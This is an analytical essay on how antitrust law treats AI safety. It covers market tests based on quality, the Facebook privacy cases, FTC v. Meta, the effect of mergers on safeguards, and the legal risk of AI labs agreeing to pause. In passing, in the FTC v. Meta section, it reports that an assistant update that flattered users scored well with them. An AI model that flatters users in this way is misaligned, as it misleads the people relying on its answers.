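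To decide whether AI assistants and search engines are in the same market, an authority can imagine one company that owns every assistant and earns $20 a year from each of its 100 users, for a total of $2,000. The company then stops running a second check on medical answers, which saves it $1 per user, so it earns $21 from each user who stays. Its total rises if four users leave for search engines (96 × $21 = $2,016) and falls if five do (95 × $21 = $1,995). Assistants are therefore a separate market if four or fewer would leave, and the market includes search engines if more would.

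The authority still has to decide whether dropping the check is a 5 percent fall in quality, and that depends on how it measures quality. If an assistant answers 96 percent of medical questions safely, a 5 percent fall in safe answers lowers that share to 91.2 percent and raises the unsafe share from 4 percent to 8.8 percent. A 5 percent rise in unsafe answers raises the unsafe share only to 4.2 percent.

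The test fails for safeguards that users cannot see. If users don't notice that the second check has gone, they won't leave, and assistants will look like a separate market however close a substitute search engines are. By the same reasoning, one small assistant with a dozen rivals would count as a market of its own, because its company could also drop the check without losing users. Strictly, the test starts from the quality that competition would produce, and competition might already have removed a check that wins no users. But companies keep some protections out of conscience or fear of lawsuits, and those are the ones an authority would worry about losing.

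A better approach would be to define the market using something users notice, such as the number of free messages a day, and then examine changes to the safeguards separately. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the discussion on Quality Considerations in the Zero-Price Economy* (2020) recommends other indicators, including how much attention users give a service, how many also use its rivals and how often firms improve their products.

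Safety must also be weighed against helpfulness. Suppose the update that removes the medical check also makes answers faster, and the average user values the speed at $15 a year and the check at $10. The assistant is now worth $5 a year more to that user, although more competition might have given users both. If the lost safeguard had instead protected fraud victims, the test would show no fall in quality, because it measures only what matters to users.

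A change in users' tastes can also look like a fall in quality. A lower refusal rate, for example, may reflect either weaker safeguards or a larger share of novelists among the users. An authority could distinguish the two by testing every version of the model with the same harmful and harmless requests. If the share of harmful requests the model helped with rose from 2 to 6 percent while the rate of mistaken refusals stayed the same, the safeguards would have weakened, regardless of who the users were.

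### Privacy as quality in Europe

When Microsoft bought the professional network LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission treated privacy as something such networks compete on. It feared that Microsoft would build LinkedIn into Windows and Office and draw users away from rivals, including Xing, a German network that seemed to offer more privacy, leaving people who cared about privacy with less choice. The Commission approved the purchase after Microsoft promised that for five years it would let computer makers and users do without LinkedIn on Windows and keep Office open to rival networks. Because the Commission protected the rivals that offered more privacy, it never had to measure a fall in privacy.

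In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, held that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites. The authority used the EU's privacy law to judge what fair terms would have been, and ordered Facebook to stop combining the data without voluntary consent.

A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order, doubting that the terms harmed competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reinstated it in 2020 on a different ground. It reasoned that a competitive market would have offered a less personalized service that collected less data, which some users would have preferred. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider breaches of privacy law when it examines an abuse of dominance, provided it cooperates with the privacy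 regulators. The court also held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary data use without giving up the whole service, though the company may charge "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent version if necessary. Meta gave users more control over combining their data, and the authority closed the case in October 2024.

The German approach avoids measuring quality by using a legal duty as the standard. The EU's AI Act might provide such a standard if a dominant AI provider neglected its testing duties, but no court has decided this. The approach also doesn't cover small providers, because it applies only to dominant firms.

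### Advertising and quality in FTC v. Meta

In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the 2025 trial. Since Facebook and Instagram had always been free, the FTC argued that Meta had raised their "quality-adjusted price" by making them worse. Judge James Boasberg rejected each part of the argument.

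The FTC pointed first to the rising number of ads. Boasberg replied that ads are only one part of quality, that the apps had gained many features, and that the ads had become more relevant. Meta estimated that showing teenagers 80 percent fewer ads would have made them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. In Europe, where Meta had to offer ad-free versions for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in 10,000 subscribed.

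That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The OECD describes a "free effect", in which people who have had something for nothing resist paying for it. Someone who won't pay €6 to remove advertisements may still prefer a free app with fewer of them.

The FTC also relied on surveys in which users' opinion of Meta's apps had fallen. Boasberg found that the answers mostly reflected news coverage. Opinions improved when Mark Zuckerberg announced large gifts to charity, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. A survey of trust in AI companies would be open to the same objection, especially after a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

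Finally, the FTC claimed that Meta showed users too few posts from friends, although users said they wanted more. Meta had tried showing 20 percent more and 20 percent fewer, but neither change had much effect on time spent on Facebook. Short videos from strangers, however, raised time on Instagram by almost half. Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

The ruling treats time spent as a sign of quality, which is its least reassuring part for AI safety. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, an addictive service takes more of people's time but benefits them less. ChatGPT's flattering update also did well in the tests that measured whether users liked it. A court that followed the ruling's reasoning could mistake a flattering assistant for a better one.

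Meta won because Boasberg put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram. He gave most weight to an experiment with 6,000 people, in which Meta's expert paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two thirds and moved much of the time to YouTube and TikTok. Researchers could run the same experiment with AI assistants. It would show where people go when they are paid to use an assistant less, but not whether they would notice weaker safeguards. Boasberg acknowledged that no evidence in the case directly measured how users would respond to a small fall in quality.

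He also left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved less than they would have with more competition, but held that the FTC had to prove a monopoly first. A similar case against an AI provider would be difficult because American courts rarely infer a monopoly from a market share below half, and ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen to 46 percent by May 2026.

### Would fewer firms make assistants safer?

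Competition law assumes that customers do better when firms have rivals. Whether this holds for safety depends on the kind of protection, as a merger of the firms in the two-firm model shows. Suppose m is $20, t is $10, g is 0.1, outsiders gain as much as users, and courts make firms pay for half the harm to outsiders. The table shows the amount of safety per user, assuming users have nowhere else to go after the merger.

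| Protection | Two rivals | Merged firm, separate safety work for each assistant | Merged firm, the same safety work for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see part of its value (f = 0.3) | $5.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| It puts users off (f = −0.2) | $0.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |

The merged firm no longer has to win users from a rival, so it does less of what they like and more of what they dislike. It can also save money by doing its research once and using it in both assistants. But without the threat of liability it would supply neither protection, whereas the two rivals would still supply $3 of the visible one.

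The case for concentration is strongest for strict refusals and for tests that delay a release. In most models of AI races, more firms bring more danger. But this case depends on something other than customers making the firm careful. The case for rivalry is strongest for accuracy and other things users can judge, and evidence from England's hospitals supports it. Even for safety that protects people other than users, a merger is a drastic way to get longer testing, because it would last for decades, while a rule on testing could change with the technology.

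Authorities have so far mostly used consumer law against harm from AI assistants. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its answers might be invented, and closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Neither authority had to show that a company was dominant. The European Commission did use competition law in December 2025, when it began investigating Meta's terms that keep rival assistants off WhatsApp, but that case is about rivals' access to users.

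### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law can also obstruct safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that labs test models together, share what they learn about dangers and pool resources, but fear of antitrust suits may deter them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is the hardest case because courts might treat it as an agreement of this kind.

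Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies competition law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

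| Arrangement | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab has a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still limits another's output |
| The labs sign an agreement to pause | A court may condemn it automatically |
| A law requires the pause | Little risk, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

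The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its members should not have to compete on price, because competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on third parties, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

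Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) presents the same society's ethics code as a model for AI. The two views are compatible because the code tells engineers to put public safety first and to work only in fields they know, which does not stop them from competing. Similarly, AI developers would face less antitrust risk in agreeing on how to test for dangerous capabilities than in agreeing on when to release a model.

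On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Leaders of rival companies expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to slow progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

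The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, rather than merely expressed the same opinion in public. They also seek to represent only people who pay. American law lets people claim antitrust damages for losses of money or property, and someone who uses ChatGPT for free would struggle to show such a loss. Users who don't subscribe, roughly eleven in twelve, therefore have little power to sue over a slowdown or an agreement to make assistants less safe.

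### The fear of a cartel

An agreement on safety standards can also keep safety low. In the two-firm model, if users see the full value of safety, each firm spends on it $10 of the $20 it earns from each user, and neither gains any users. If the firms agreed to spend nothing on safety, they would double their profit.

In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had met legitimately to discuss technical matters, as AI developers would to discuss safety. An agreement that sets a minimum and leaves everyone free to exceed it is less dangerous, but a limit on the pace of development cannot take that form, because its purpose is to hold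 everyone back.

American officials responded to Amodei's request mainly with suspicion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Earlier in the year, other senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill and had at one stage secured it (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

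Ferguson has a point about newcomers, since fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. In the release game, an agreement to wait raises the firms' profits and protects the public, so higher profits are not enough to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

### Guidance or an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust specialists whether they would prefer an exemption or official guidance. Most opposed an exemption, and many welcomed guidance. One said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had shown that their own incentives would not make it safe. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse"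 and proposes rules for holding safety talks without one.

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Brookings wants a similar statement for AI safety, covering cooperation that reveals nothing about prices or business plans. This would suit the exchange of test results and newly discovered jailbreaks, but it would not help with a pause, which is an agreement about business plans.

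The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, as Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* explains. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) extended the deadline to May 21. Several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though one of the Chamber's specialists stressed that the department would need to answer promptly.

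Guidance tells companies what the federal agencies will do, but its supporters tend to overlook that it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The subscribers could have brought their September lawsuit even if both agencies had approved the slowdown. An existing law limits damages to actual losses for joint research projects that companies register, but it was not written for agreements to hold products back.

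Only Congress could remove the antitrust risk of a pause, either with an exemption or by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Felstead considers such a requirement the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The government, rather than the companies, would then decide when to stop, and even the subscribers suing the companies say they don't object to them asking for regulation.
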